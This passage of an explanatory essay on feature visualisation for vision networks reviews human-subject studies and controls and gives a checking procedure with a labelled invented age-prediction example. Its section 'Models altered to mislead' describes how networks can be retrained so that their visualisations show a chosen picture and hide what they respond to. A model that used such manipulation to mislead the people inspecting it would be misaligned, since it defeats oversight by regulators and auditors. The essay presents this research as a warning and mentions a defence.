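This is a worst case, and Tagade and Rumbelow object that every form of testing has one. Two models can agree on an entire test set and still differ on the next input. The objection is fair, but a test set at least consists of the kind of inputs the analyst cares about, while the two extremes may resemble none of them.

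Intermediate targets help distinguish the two models. With a target of 12 and a start at $(0,0)$, gradient descent leads to about $(0.24, 0.32)$ for $f$ and $(0.32, 0.05)$ for $g$. When the input is an image with thousands of pixels, a few targets still leave most of the function unknown, so the analyst also needs to look at real examples with similar predictions.

#### Do people predict better from synthesised or real images?

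*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much people learn from extreme examples. Participants saw images that activated a unit of Inception-V1 strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. In the main experiment, with 10 people, they chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthesised images and 92% after seeing real photographs. Guessing would have given 50%, and people who saw no examples did little better.

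People were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again had the advantage, and experts and laypeople did not differ significantly. When people saw one example for each unit instead of nine, and no weakly activating images, accuracy fell to 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

Three years later, in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the test to nine networks and 767 units. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Synthesised images were again less helpful than photographs. This was true even for a network trained to resist adversarial noise, although its synthesised images were more helpful than the ordinary version's.

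The most important result for regression came from a small change to the task. The two test photographs had been the ones with the highest and lowest activations in the dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced them with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance, and photographs also became much less helpful as examples.

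A unit's 99th percentile is still a very strong response, while most of an age network's predictions are far from the extremes. The test used hidden units of classifiers, so it does not directly measure how well people would predict an age. But it gives little reason to expect that someone who had studied the oldest-looking synthesised face could guess what separates a prediction of 40 from one of 50.

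In later experiments by Fel and colleagues and by Görgün and colleagues, people did better with images from newer synthesis methods than with the Fourier images used in these studies. Fel and colleagues did not compare the synthesised images with real photographs, so their experiment cannot show whether the gap between the two has closed. They also tested only output neurons. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that reports the same experiment, suggests repeating it with directions in the network's hidden layers.

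### A picture drawn by the prior

A prior strong enough to make an image realistic can also add things to it. *MIMIC* (2025) synthesises images from models that handle both pictures and text. It keeps the activations close to those for real pictures of the target, or for pictures generated from the target's name. The result for "scuba diving" contains air bubbles, which *MIMIC* interprets as a learned association. That may be right, but pictures of scuba diving usually contain bubbles, so they could have come from the prior.

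Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that an image may need to look unnatural to show a misleading feature.

A useful control is to run the same search, with the same prior and seeds, on an untrained network of the same design. Anything that also appears there cannot be evidence of what the network learned in training. The untrained network's predictions will probably be far from 60, so the analyst first has to rescale its output to have the same average and spread over real photographs as the trained network's output.

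The control can miss errors caused by features that the generator changes together. Suppose a face generator always adds grey hair when it adds wrinkles, and the trained network uses only the wrinkles. The search on the trained network will produce both. The search on the untrained network may produce neither, because its random weights were not trained to respond to wrinkles. An analyst who compared the two results would wrongly conclude that the trained network uses grey hair. Only changing the hair and the wrinkles separately can reveal the mistake.

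### A correlate mistaken for a cause

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the argument that synthesised images, unlike photographs, isolate what causes a unit to respond. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of Inception-V1 and made two copies, each with a square covering part of the image. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. A person who knows what causes the response should be able to tell which copy still activates the unit strongly.

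They recruited 323 people online and randomly chose the units from nine layers. The table shows the accuracy for each kind of example.

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, or other combinations that included them | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthesised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, which requires no examples, would have been right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The square had a fixed size and often could not cover exactly the right feature, which limits how precisely the test measures causal understanding.

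#### Editing real inputs

The most direct way to test a suspected feature is to change it in real inputs and measure how the output changes. Tagade and Rumbelow came close to this when they tested two ideas suggested by their synthesised images. For one, the image for "academic gown" contained a light-skinned face, so they collected photographs of people in gowns. ResNet-18 recognised the gown in 72.5% of the photographs of lighter-skinned people and 60% of those of darker-skinned people. With about 50 photographs per group, this difference is little more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

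The second idea was that a face makes the network confuse a mortarboard, the flat graduation cap, with a gown. Its accuracy fell from 92.3% for caps without a face to 70.5% for caps with one, and the average probability it assigned to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. This evidence is more convincing, but photographs with and without faces differ in other ways, such as the angle and size of the cap. Comparing the same photograph before and after adding a face would remove those differences.

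Automated systems can now do much of this work for classifiers. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that can find the highest-scoring photographs, edit images from written instructions, and score the original and edited versions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) tests a written explanation of a feature by generating images that should activate the feature and others that should not. Editing is usually the better test for a regression model, because the same person appears before and after the change, and the effect is measured in years.

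#### What an edit cannot show

An edit to the input can show that a feature affects the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the feature affects the real quantity. For example, a network that predicts the severity of a lung disease from X-rays may respond to a breathing tube because doctors use tubes in severe cases. Editing the tube out of the X-ray would then lower the predicted severity, even though removing it from the patient could be fatal.

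Bykov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a classifier that gave high "Siberian husky" outputs for many photographs with snowy backgrounds. Snow may well influence that output, but it does not determine a dog's breed. Synthesised inputs can be very effective at exposing such features, as they were for the galaxy cluster in which two stray bright pixels led to a wrong prediction. To learn what causes ageing or disease, however, researchers need experiments or other evidence from outside the network.

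### Models altered to mislead

All the failures so far can happen by accident, but Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can also make its visualisations misleading on purpose. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that distinguishes photographs from synthesised images and handles them differently. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, but the researchers could make its visualisations show anything they chose, including the *Mona Lisa*. With another technique, they made the visualisations for all 512 units in one layer of a second classifier look nearly the same without affecting its accuracy.

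Someone inspecting the network's structure could discover such additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this problem by retraining existing weights instead of adding parts. Their method works because a search from noise passes through images that never occur in practice. Retraining can change how the network behaves on those images, leading the search towards a chosen picture, while keeping its responses to real images nearly the same.

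The method worked on several image models, including vision transformers. In small networks, the search reproduced the chosen picture almost perfectly. In larger ones, it often recovered only some of the picture's features or its general layout. Bareeva and colleagues also propose a defence that helps reveal what the unit really responds to.

Most of these experiments used classification networks, but the basic idea doesn't require classes. Someone selling a model that estimates insurance risk could in principle hide a feature that a regulator would object to, so a regulator should never rely on synthesised inputs alone. Starting the search from real examples may help, since the attack assumes a particular kind of starting point. Editing real inputs is safer because the altered model still has to give its usual predictions for them.

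### A checking procedure

The first step tests the method and the others test a particular result, so an analyst who uses the same method on several networks only needs to do the first step once for each type of input.

1. **Test the method on a regressor whose rule is known.** For example, generate images that contain a disc and a square of independent sizes, and train a network to predict the disc's diameter. A search for a diameter of 30 pixels should change the disc and leave the square alone. If it does not, the network may have learned something else, such as total brightness, so it is worth editing a few images to find out. A hand-written formula avoids this ambiguity but is a less realistic test.
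2. **Repeat the search from several seeds.** Use noise and real examples, and keep every result, including searches that missed the target. If the images all look alike, add a reward for differences between them before concluding that there is only one solution.
3. **Shift and blur the input.** Do the same to about a hundred real examples with similar predictions. If the synthesised input's prediction changes more than almost all of theirs, it depends on details that real inputs do not depend on.
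4. **Score the input with an independently trained network.** Compare the disagreement with how much the two networks disagree about the same real examples. Check the seed on both networks too, because they may have disagreed before the search began.
5. **Compare the input with real examples that have similar predictions.** Look at them side by side, then compare their activations in several layers. A feature that appears in every synthesised face for age 60 but in hardly any real face predicted at 60 is probably not how the network usually arrives at that age.
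6. **Run the same prior on an untrained network.** Keep the seeds, the number of steps and all other settings the same, and rescale the output. Treat any feature that appears in both sets of images as a product of the prior until an edit shows otherwise.
7. **Edit the suspected feature in real inputs and measure the change.** Add it to some examples and remove it from others. As a control, make an equally large edit that leaves the feature intact. Report the average change in the output's unit and how much it varies between examples.

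Running the quicker checks first also saves time. Shifting an image takes seconds, whereas training a second network may take days and is pointless if the image has already failed a quicker check.

Some failures are more serious than others. An image that fails only the comparison with real examples may still reveal a weakness in the network. If an image passes every check except the last, it provides a hypothesis about a feature, because nobody has yet shown that the feature changes the prediction for a real person. If the edit works but the synthesised image looks strange, the conclusion should rest on the edit.

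### An invented example: a face for age 60

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst starts from a photograph for which an age network predicts 40, and searches for an image with a predicted age of 60. The final image has deeper lines around the eyes and greyer hair. The analyst then shifts this image by two pixels, and also scores it with a retrained network that has the same design and training data but started from different random weights.

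| Image | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting photograph | 40 | 40 |
| Synthesised image | 60 | 41 |
| Synthesised image, shifted by two pixels | 47 | – |

For real photographs, the same shift changes the original network's prediction by about one year, and the two networks' predictions differ by about three years on average.

The search raised the predicted age by 20 years, but the shift removed 13 of those years. Most of the increase therefore depends on exact pixel alignment, which is typical of noise. The retrained network's prediction rose by only one year, less than the two networks' predictions usually differ. So although the lines and grey hair are the most visible changes, the analyst has no good reason to believe that they produced the prediction of 60.

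The remaining seven years could come from noise that partly survives the shift, or from a broader pattern that only the original network uses. The lines and the grey hair are unlikely to account for much of the increase unless the two networks treat them very differently. Returning the eyes and hair to their original state, one at a time, would show how much each contributes. Scoring the shifted image with the retrained network would not show where the increase comes from.

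The search reached 60 through easier changes, without making the wrinkles deep enough to matter, so the original network may still use wrinkles to predict age. The face belongs to nobody, so 41 is not its correct age. The retrained network is useful because it was not used in the search, even if its predictions are no more accurate.

The analyst can repeat the search with random shifts and a stronger penalty on noise, then check the result with a blur as well as a shift. Suppose the original network predicts an age of 60 for the new image and 58 after a slight blur, while the retrained network predicts 56. Suppose also that searches from ten different photographs all deepen the lines around the eyes, but only four make the hair greyer. The lines are then a much better candidate than the hair for a feature the network uses to predict age, although the prior could still have produced them.

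The same search on an untrained network leaves the eyes unchanged. The analyst then smooths the lines around the eyes in 200 real photographs of people the network predicts to be about 60, and the predicted age falls by six years on average. Smoothing an equal area of the cheeks lowers it by one year. The analyst can now say that lines around the eyes raise this network's predictions for such people.
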